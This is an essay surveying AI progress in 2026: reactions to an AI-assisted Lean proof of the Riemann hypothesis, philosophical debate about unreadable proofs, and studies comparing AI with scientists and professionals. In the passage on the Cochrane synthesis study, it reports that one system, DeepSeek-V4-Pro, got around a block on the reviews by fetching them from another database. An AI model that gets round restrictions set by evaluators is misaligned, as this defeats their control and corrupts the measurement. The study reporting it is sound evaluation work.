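No human has read the 17 million lines. Cutts (2026) estimates in *AI is turning math into a science* that reading them once, without trying to understand them, would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days. Alpöge said he had not posted a version in ordinary mathematical prose because it would be more than 250,000 pages of "slop". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he admitted three days later that this figure was a joke. The write-up is about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge thinks most of it is unnecessary.

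The number of lines is a poor guide to how long a readable proof would have to be, because a formal proof has to spell out background theory that a journal article would cite. Udinmwen reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) that in September Claude had turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean.

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how the proof was shortened and explained in the first ten days. A group at Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had three AI systems write a 265-page explanation and then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude to draft a 73-page account that states which steps the reader still has to take on trust.

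### The other results of 2026

The Riemann proof came at the end of six months in which AI solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the start to May, when an OpenAI model resolved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In July Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of results at once.

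The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers use methods that come within a guaranteed distance of the best answer. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, improving the guarantee even slightly is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI's proof uses a completely new construction.

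Pagel, with Claude's help, used a Wikipedia list to count the famous open problems solved each year. Mathematicians solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. In 2026 the count was 13, all solved with AI. The list is informal, and one of the 13 is a proposed theory of quantum gravity, which nobody can check in Lean.

### Finding proofs and digesting them

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had warned of this situation three months earlier, writing in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. He did not expect that result to be the Riemann hypothesis, since he had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of it.

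In his essay, Tao writes that mathematicians who solve a problem want a correct proof. They also want somebody to explain it clearly, other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and the result to enter the textbooks in its best form. While proofs were scarce, mathematicians could reward whoever found one first and rely on the other steps to follow. If AI makes proofs abundant, those later steps become the bottleneck. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for finding proofs and more for digesting them, through explaining, refereeing and writing textbooks.

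He also thinks a proof can be too polished. When human authors find a step hard, they tend to leave traces of the difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can see from these where to slow down. AI tools often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the interesting ones.

Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes from The Register, described the same gap. He did not doubt that the theorem is true, but said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Pagel likewise calls the truth of the hypothesis almost the least interesting part of the news. She expects the code to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. Mathematicians evidently want to find out. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk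 on the proof.

Kit Yates, a mathematician and writer, concludes that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the news to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has gone. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are more cheerful. They compare credit for theorems to gold in a city that is visited by strangers who can make gold from anything. Gold stops working as money, so people have to value something else. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest that mathematicians value deep understanding, judgment and teaching. Etingof discloses that he has consulted for Anthropic since July.

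*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that Tao's list begins only once somebody has a claim to prove, so it may leave out an earlier stage of mathematics. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing noticed that a clerk mechanically following rules could be treated as a mathematical object, and the proofs came afterwards. Alpöge seems to agree, since he says the real lesson of the proof is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. It is too early to say whether the chain of theta lifts is a new concept of that kind or a clever use of old ones.

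Explaining proofs may not stay human work for long either. AI, directed by a mathematician, drafted most of the shorter, more readable versions that appeared in November. Tao's advice to value digestion is sound whoever does it, but it doesn't guarantee mathematicians a job that AI can't do. The only part of digestion that is safe by definition is a mathematician's own understanding of a proof, which a machine can help with by explaining but can't do for them.

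The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the prize rules come from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether to pay, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

### Whether a proof must give people understanding

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than Tao or Buzzard. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue roughly as follows:

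- A proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle check it themselves.
- People can check an argument and pass it on only if they can understand it.
- Nobody understands the 17 million lines.
- The Lean file therefore lacks what proofs are for, and AI does not threaten mathematics.

The weakest connection is between checking a proof and understanding it. Nobody could read the Riemann proof, but it was right, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can check it by running con-leche, which requires trusting the software but not Alpöge. Understanding a proof is also a poor guarantee that it is correct. On the day of the announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Human readers could follow it, and one expert had been reading it for months. McBurnett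 reports that about 90 people with AI agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. The proof failed because the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

De Toffoli and Duede's claim about what mathematicians value is better supported, because the standard they describe is much older than the Riemann proof. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, not by meeting a quota of theorems. A year before Alpöge's announcement, Jordan Ellenberg said that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count as a proof, and that "I just don't care that that exists". De Toffoli also argued in 2021 that mathematical justification depends on arguments people can share.

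Mathematicians have not usually required that a proof be understood before they call a theorem proved. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations that nobody could check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that accepting this would change what "proof" meant. Many mathematicians also disliked the proof, but they accepted the theorem. The classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up well over 10,000 pages by many authors, is a weaker precedent because somebody understood each part, even if nobody had read the whole.

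So mathematicians have long wanted proofs that people can follow, but requiring this before a result counts as proved is mostly new. Oddly, the requirement also means that if Rubinstein's outline becomes a complete proof that people can follow, the Riemann hypothesis would change from unproved to proved without anyone finding a mistake in the original or adding a new idea.

Even if only arguments people understand counted as proofs, the conclusion about AI would not follow. A mathematician who hoped to be the first to prove the hypothesis has still lost that chance. An AI that can write proofs people understand would also threaten more of a mathematician's work than one that can't.

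### Turing's objections

Turing heard similar arguments long before any machine could do research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed asking whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation, and answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think.

Turing called one of them the "heads in the sand" objection. It holds that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope that they can't. Turing thought people seldom put it so openly, and that it was strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think it worth refuting and suggested consolation instead. De Toffoli and Duede give reasons for their view, so it would be unfair to dismiss it as wishful thinking. But the summary printed with their article ends with relief that mathematics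 is apparently not under threat, which is a good reason to check their argument carefully.

Another objection was that a machine will never do some particular thing. Turing's examples include having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people rarely gave any argument for such claims, but had seen many clumsy, single-purpose machines and concluded that all machines must be like that.

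The reactions before November 2026 were mostly more careful than this. Scientific American's report that Claude had made no progress on the Riemann hypothesis was about one result, not what AI could ever do, and Tao's guess was about timing. Claims about the later stages come closer to Turing's X. Tao thinks AI is least able to speed up the process of getting a result into textbooks, but he supports this by saying that the process depends on broad agreement among people.

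The objection that Turing took from a lecture by the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson is the closest to De Toffoli and Duede's. Jefferson would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Like De Toffoli and Duede, he accepted that a machine might produce the right result but required something more. He required thoughts and feelings inside the machine, which are hard to check for, while De Toffoli and Duede require human readers to understand the proof, which anyone can test by asking a mathematician to explain it.

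Turing also answered an objection specific to mathematics. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and critics concluded that machines have a limit that human minds don't. Turing replied that nobody had shown that human minds are free of such limits. The Riemann proof shows that the limit on machines didn't prevent one from helping to prove what no mathematician had managed to, though it doesn't settle the dispute about human minds.

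### Chess, Go and the AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence, or as distinctively human, once machines have it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described it by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might rather talk about poetry than play. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told the New York Times that year that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov in 1997.

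Hofstadter changed his standard after a machine had met the old one, but this was also a reasonable response to evidence. He had predicted what chess requires, and the victory of Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess, refuted his prediction. He went too far only if he meant that Kasparov's play involved no thought, and he said he didn't mean that.

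Some people then moved the test to Go, which has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's methods. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the same newspaper that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Expert commentators thought its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. Yates suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The comparison fits Claude's suggestion of √X theta lifts fairly well because both surprised an expert, but Go players could study the move the same evening.

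Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a version of the AI effect in *The AI Effect* (2023). They identified which traits people thought AI shared with humans, such as using logic and remembering things, and which people thought were distinctively human, such as having morals, humour and relationships. In their experiments, people who had read about advances in AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential to being human than other participants did.

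The experiments are good evidence that news about AI changes people's answers about what is essential to being human, because the researchers decided who read it. They are weaker evidence that people are being defensive. What is essential to being human may depend partly on what humans are being compared with. A person stands out from a dog for using logic and language, but from a computer for having friends. Someone who changes their answer after reading about AI may be protecting human pride, or may have a new comparison in mind. The participants also rated general traits rather than a piece of work, so the results can't show why a mathematician would call the Riemann proof empty.

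### When a changed standard is evasion

When people change their view, the timing is some evidence of their motive. Ellenberg rejected a huge Lean proof while it was still hypothetical, and Tao published his rule about unexplained proofs in August, so neither was reacting to the loss of the Riemann hypothesis. Many of the fiction writers in Chakrabarty's study learned that readers had preferred the AI's passages and just afterwards decided that process matters more than results. But timing alone doesn't settle the motive. Hofstadter was right to change his mind about chess after Deep Blue's win, because he had learned something about chess from it.

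Whether people also apply the new standard to human work is more telling. Tao does, since he would refuse to publish any result whose authors can't give a clear expert talk about it, whether or not they used AI. A critic who rejects the Riemann proof because no person can check it by hand should have the same doubts about the four-colour theorem, or explain how the two cases differ.

Someone who changes standards honestly also admits what the machine has achieved by the old standard. Buzzard's remark passes this test because he accepts the theorem and says what is still missing. The phrase "empty triumph" fails it because mathematicians had wanted a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, even if that was not all they wanted.

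The readable versions of the proof will soon be a better test. People who said in November that the proof lacked an explanation should be impressed if an AI supplies a good one. If they decide instead that explaining proofs was always clerical work, they will have changed the standard so that the machine can't meet it.

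## Reviewing papers, building theories and choosing experiments

At a conference in Abu Dhabi in early November 2026, less than three weeks before Alpöge released the Riemann proof, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that at the start of the year AI was mostly not as smart as "our smartest scientists". "And now it's ..." he said (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*).

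Computers can check a proof, but they can't verify most of what scientists do. Scientists judge one another's papers, explain results, choose which experiment to run next and draw conclusions from dozens of conflicting studies. Researchers have tested AI on each of these tasks separately, and the results vary widely between tasks.

### Reviewing papers

Journals usually ask a few specialists to criticise a paper before publishing it, a process called peer review. Early tests of AI reviewers mostly checked whether they reached the same verdicts as people. But human verdicts are a poor standard because they are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers independently, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

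Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, looked at individual criticisms instead. They took 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, along with their published reviews, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. The models could also read the supplementary files and any code. 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. A criticism counted as fully good if it was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer and said which AI reviewers were at least as good.

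| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were fully good | Papers on which the AI matched or beat the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 30.3% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% | – |

The 48.6% includes ties, so the scientists thought the best human reviewer did better on slightly more than half of the papers. But the best of about three reviewers is a high standard. Without ties, a model exactly as good as each of three reviewers would beat the best of them on only a quarter of papers. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, which may have affected their ratings.

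GPT-5.2's lead in the percentage of fully good criticisms overstates its advantage as a reviewer. Kim and colleagues told the models to make at most five criticisms, while the human reviewers could make as many as they liked. They regard the limit as a handicap for AI, but it probably raised AI's percentages. A reviewer who makes three serious points and six small corrections will score only 33% if just the serious points count as fully good. By the study's counts, the best human made about ten criticisms per paper, five of them fully good, while GPT-5.2 made about four, with two or three fully good. An author would have got more useful criticism from the human, but would have had to sort through more comments.

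The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The specialist replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps that material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. An outsider might agree with the model and think the custom is bad. Another common error, saying that something was missing when it was in the paper, can't be defended in this way. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the study included a procedure, with its own equation, to correct it.

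The models did better at tedious checking. GPT-5.2 compared the formulas in a quantum physics paper with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the researchers had used. The specialist was impressed and admitted that they don't usually check code because it takes too long.

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of these were correct. A journal could therefore gain from adding an AI reviewer. A second and third would add less, because AI reviewers repeat one another. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from humans.

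These models date from late 2025, and it is unclear how much better newer ones are. Kim and colleagues built an automated version of the test, on which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored no higher overall than their predecessors. But an AI judge rates the criticisms, and it passed 89% of GPT-5.2's, whereas the scientists had passed only 60%, so its scores are weak evidence about the newer models.

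### Predicting results and explaining them

A good theory should predict results that its author hasn't seen. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. All of them received a list of features of published academic papers, such as the share of female authors or whether the journal was in social science. They predicted which features, and which pairs of features, best indicated that a paper discussed racial inequality, then did the same for gender inequality. They also drew a diagram of causes and wrote an explanation.

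Li and colleagues compared the predictions with patterns that a statistical analysis found in a large collection of papers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is the score expected from guessing, and −1 means every prediction was the wrong way round. The last two columns show the score after combining everyone's predictions into one.

| Prediction | Average scientist | Average AI model | Scientists combined | AI models combined |
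|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs of features | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The average model did better than the average scientist at two of the four tasks, and by a wide margin at the one on pairs of features for race. As a group, the scientists did better than the models on single features, but only the difference for race was statistically significant.

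Combining predictions helped the scientists more than the models because the scientists made more varied mistakes. Suppose four people each name two features, and all four name the same right one and one wrong one. If their wrong answers all differ, the right feature gets four votes and each wrong one gets one. If they all give the same wrong answer, both features get four votes and combining the answers doesn't help. The scientists' predictions were on average 86% more varied than the models', and their advantage on single features remained when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size. Language models learn from much of the same text, which may be why combining 25 of them improves so little on using one.

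A varied group can't correct a mistake that nearly all its members make. The share of Asian authors was one of the best indicators that a paper discussed gender inequality, but only 6 of the 98 people and models chose it. Most seem to have treated only gender-related features as relevant.

After seeing the real patterns, both the scientists and the models could revise their explanations. The models changed theirs 42% more, measured by the difference in meaning between the original and revised texts. The scientists changed their explanations more when their predictions had been worse, but the size of the models' revisions had no clear relation to how wrong their predictions had been. Li and colleagues suspect that the models were writing a new answer each time rather than correcting the old one.

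Two senior academics rated some of the theories without knowing who had written them, and an AI model rated all of them. Both preferred the AI theories, even to those of senior researchers. But the AI explanations were more than twice as long and had more causes and connections. The AI model gave longer explanations higher ratings, but more complex theories did not predict the data any better. So the ratings are poor evidence that the AI theories were closer to the truth.

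The scientists may also not have tried their hardest. Half of them finished the whole survey in a little over two hours, whereas a researcher would spend months developing a theory for publication. Li and colleagues recommend that future studies reward accuracy. The study also covers a single subject, and only 17 of the 73 scientists had published on it.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal*, by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, has a firmer standard than the ratings of theories, because each of its eight AI research tasks ends with a measured result. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret but describe a similar one that they left out. In it, the researcher chooses training text for a small language model from a large collection of web pages in nine languages, and the model's score depends equally on all nine. Very little of the text is in Zulu, so the researcher has to run experiments to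 find out whether to repeat the Zulu pages or use the space for something else.

The person or model being tested only describes each experiment. The shared coding agent carries it out and is not told whether the description came from a person or a model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip and 120 hours overall. The 24 people came from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and read up on the field for at least four hours beforehand.

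The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt. If the human needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score, the model would need about 17. This does not mean that the model's final results were 2.3 times as good, or that it would make science go 2.3 times as fast. Chip time also excludes the model's thinking, but that was cheap, since a whole attempt by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for a person, including salary.

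The 95% confidence interval for the 2.3 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and the results vary enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving it out for everyone hardly changes the figure. Since the comparison is with the best human attempt on each task, even the low end would be a real achievement.

Models were still weak at checking their results, which a supervisor would notice. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

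None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the human solutions. Most people and the better models combined published methods, as many good papers do.

The tasks are tidier than most research because the researcher gets a reliable score after every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. That drop could be due to chance, and nobody tested people under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show that people handle messy problems better than the model does.

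*TasteVal* also gives everyone the problem to solve, although choosing a problem is often the most important decision a scientist makes. Anthropic has tried to test part of this skill with a benchmark called TASTE, in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for research on AI safety. The correct answers are the preferences of experienced researchers, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with 77% of them. Such a test can show that a model matches human judgment but not that it exceeds it, because any disagreement counts as an error. To find out whose judgment is better, someone would have to carry out the proposals.

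### Summarising evidence

Doctors can't read every new study, so they rely on specialists' summaries. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, with references. Three AI models answered the same ten questions after searching a medical database. Each specialist then compared the four answers to each of five questions that other specialists had answered, without being told which answer was human.

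They ranked the specialist's summary first in 26 of 50 comparisons, about twice as often as expected if all four were equally good. The specialists' summaries scored significantly higher than GPT-4o's on every measure, and higher than Llama 3.1's on every measure except correctness. None of the differences between the specialists' summaries and those by an unspecified version of Anthropic's Sonnet was statistically significant. The two scored almost the same for correctness (9.14 and 9.12 out of 10), but the specialists' summaries averaged 8.14 for usefulness and Sonnet's 7.34, a gap that narrowly missed significance.

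GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do. The AI systems also worked from paper abstracts, while the specialists could draw on the full text and an average of 22 years of medical experience. The blinding was only partly successful, because the judges picked out the human summary 64% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Some may have favoured a text because they thought a colleague had written it.

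In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) set a much harder task. Cochrane reviews are summaries of medical evidence by teams of experts who search for all the relevant studies and assess their quality. Jung and colleagues turned more than 9,000 of these reviews into questions and had eight AI systems answer them from the open web, with the reviews themselves blocked. One system, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the block by recalling a review's identification number and fetching the review from another database, until the researchers closed that route.

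They broke each answer into single facts and combined two measures. Precision (P) is roughly the share of the AI's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall (R) is the share of the review's conclusions that the AI included. The combined score is

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337, about what an answer with 40% precision and 30% recall would score (2 × 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.34).

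That is a poor result for anyone who wants to rely on such answers, but it doesn't show how AI compares with people, because the experts' conclusions are the answer key and get a perfect score by definition. A second team of experts might well emphasise different facts and lose points too. The two doctors who checked the grading agreed on only 69% of their judgments about precision. A fair comparison would give a new question to an AI system and two separate human teams, and have other experts judge all three reviews blind.

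The results for ordinary products are more worrying. Services such as Google's AI Overview and OpenEvidence, which many American doctors use, scored between 0.36 and 0.52 even though they could look up the Cochrane review.

### Whole papers

Some systems carry out a research project from idea to finished paper. The best known is the AI Scientist, which Chris Lu and colleagues described in Nature in 2026. It generates a machine learning idea, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a machine learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. This was a first, but workshops are much easier to get into than the main conference, and the developers had chosen which papers to send.

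A similar system writes papers about AI for medicine. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had ten experts rate its papers and human ones without knowing which were which. The researchers conclude that the system's papers were close to the standard of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical imaging, and better than those from two other conferences. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a conference about AI scientists, where reviewers may be unusually sympathetic.

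Both systems work in fields where experiments are computer programs. The ratings also reflect how a paper reads, but its value depends on whether its results hold up and whether anyone can use them, and neither test followed the papers long enough to measure that.

### Laboratories and fieldwork

Much of science is manual work. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do it, including neuroscientists who implant sensors in the brains of rodents, a researcher who follows chimpanzees through forests in the Republic of Congo, and physicists who make tiny fuel capsules for nuclear fusion. Five used AI every day, but they saw three obstacles to using it for the physical part of their work: a mistake could waste months or hurt someone, it is hard to use a computer in a clean room or on a volcano, and AI lacks the practical knowledge that people gain by handling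 things.

The last point is a serious problem for language models, because if a physicist can feel that a capsule is wrong but can't say how, nobody has written that knowledge down for a model to learn. The first obstacle may shrink as AI becomes more reliable, and the second is about equipment. One of the 12 also wanted to keep doing "the actual work" personally, a preference that would remain however good the machines became. Most of the group would welcome AI that kept records, watched for lapses of attention or did chores.

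These are the opinions of 12 people, most of whom had chatbots in mind, and the study did not test what AI can do. Robots handle some routine laboratory tasks, such as measuring out liquids, but they are expensive and inflexible, so most university laboratories still do these tasks by hand. None of the studies above compared an AI-controlled robot with an experienced technician on a delicate procedure that was new to both.

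### How people received Altman's claim

Reporters disagreed about what Altman had claimed. The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) kept his meaning, but *OpenAI CEO'su Altman yapay zekanın şu an çoğu bilim insanından zeki olduğunu*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reported that he said AI is smarter than most scientists. That is a much weaker claim, since most scientists are not among the smartest.

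Landymore mainly mocked the claim. The article calls such claims a marketing strategy and includes the line "Sure, Sam." Altman has an obvious interest in the claim. In December he went further, predicting that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known to humanity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). But Landymore concedes that OpenAI's older boast of "PhD-level" intelligence seemed to come true, "sort of", in 2026.

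InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект уже розумніший за найкращих учених світу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Landymore's article, says scientists are sceptical. The only specific objection it reports is a researcher's accusation that OpenAI misused their work in solving the Navier-Stokes problem. If true, this would be a good reason to give OpenAI less credit, but it would show little about how its models compare with scientists in general.

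Kim and colleagues report that many scientists have a more basic doubt about AI reviewers, which they see as probabilistic systems with no expertise. Li and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that language models only recombine phrases they have seen. Two findings weaken these objections. GPT-5.2 found real faults that no human reviewer had mentioned, and the models in Li's study predicted patterns they had not been shown. The scientists who rated the AI reviews had better grounds for criticism, because they could point to the line in the paper that the model had missed.

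Altman's claim goes beyond this evidence, because none of these studies compared AI with the smartest scientists. The human competitors were reviewers chosen by journals, doctoral students, headache specialists and recruited AI researchers. The studies also did not test the choice of problem, which is a large part of what makes a scientist outstanding. A fair test of that would give scientists and AI systems the same budget, let each choose what to work on, and have specialists judge the results blind several years later, though the models tested would be out of date by then.

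## Professional work across 44 occupations

Altman compared AI with the smartest scientists, but most professionals do more ordinary work, such as preparing a sales forecast or a legal memo. The broadest test of AI on such work is GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in September 2025 and named after gross domestic product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI built the benchmark.

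### How GDPval works

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP, including finance, healthcare, manufacturing and government. Within each sector, it looked for the mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. The researchers took each occupation's list of tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had GPT-4o label every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, with important and frequent tasks counting for more. The 44 occupations include lawyers, accountants, software developers, registered nurses, concierges and private detectives, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

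Members of these occupations wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished work. Reviewers checked each task about five times. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, but the main results come from a public set of 220, five for each. These public tasks take an expert almost seven hours each on average.

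One public task in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is for an audio technician with a touring band. The technician has to draw a one-page stage plot, a diagram that shows staff at each venue where to put the band's equipment. The two singers wear earpieces but also want loudspeakers in front of them. The drummer sings too, without an earpiece, and the bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar. The PDF needs an icon for every amplifier, microphone and loudspeaker, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

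The request puts the front of the stage at the bottom of the page and numbers the loudspeakers counterclockwise from stage right. Stage right is the performers' right, so it is on the left of the page, and the correct order is bass, first singer, second singer, guitar, drums. A model that mistook stage right for the right of the page would draw the stage in mirror image.

Another expert in the same occupation then compares a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. In the original study, each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. OpenAI usually quotes wins plus ties, a more flattering figure than the win rate.

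### From 47.6% to 84.9%

The best model in September 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the experts. The paper first described this as "just over half the tasks", but Patwardhan and colleagues corrected that to "just under half" in a later version.

Scores then rose quickly. The top model had reached about 74% by the time Patwardhan and colleagues made their poster for a 2026 conference. The newest percentages come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published in April 2026. All the figures in the table include ties.

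| Model | Wins plus ties | Experts won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (September 2025) | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (April 2026) | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 15.1% |

GPT-5.5 very likely won more comparisons than the experts did, even with ties excluded. The experts won so few that about 70% of the comparisons would have to be ties for the two sides to have won equally often.

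OpenAI has since stopped featuring these percentages. In July, its *GPT-5.6* (2026) gave ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of the test that the company Artificial Analysis runs. In September, *GPT-6 Astra* left out GDPval and listed harder tests, including Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows in 55 fields. Astra scored 59.3% on that exam.

GDPval-AA compares models with one another and gives them chess-style Elo ratings, so its scores are not percentages of wins or ties against experts. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These three are effectively level, because a nine-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 51% of the time and each rating is uncertain by about 25 points. An AI model judged the first version of GDPval-AA, according to *Independent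 AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, whereas human experts did the judging in OpenAI's original study.

### Objections to the test

Graders may reward work for looking good. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% for plain text, but 45% to 48% for PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude was especially good at layout, and that telling GPT-5 to check its files for errors and bad formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points. The blinding was also imperfect, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

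But layout is part of the job when a client asks for slides. The occupations that deliver plain text also differ from those that deliver spreadsheets, so appearance may not explain the whole gap. The graders had to justify their choices, and their most common reason for preferring the expert's work was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions, so they were evidently judging more than appearance.

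Another objection is that GDPval's requests specify exactly what to do, while professionals often have to find out what a client needs. Graders considered 89% of the requests well specified. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. The researchers tested only GPT-5 with the shorter requests, and people would probably have done worse with less information too. In the main test, the human work also had an advantage because it came from the professionals who designed the tasks and knew what they wanted.

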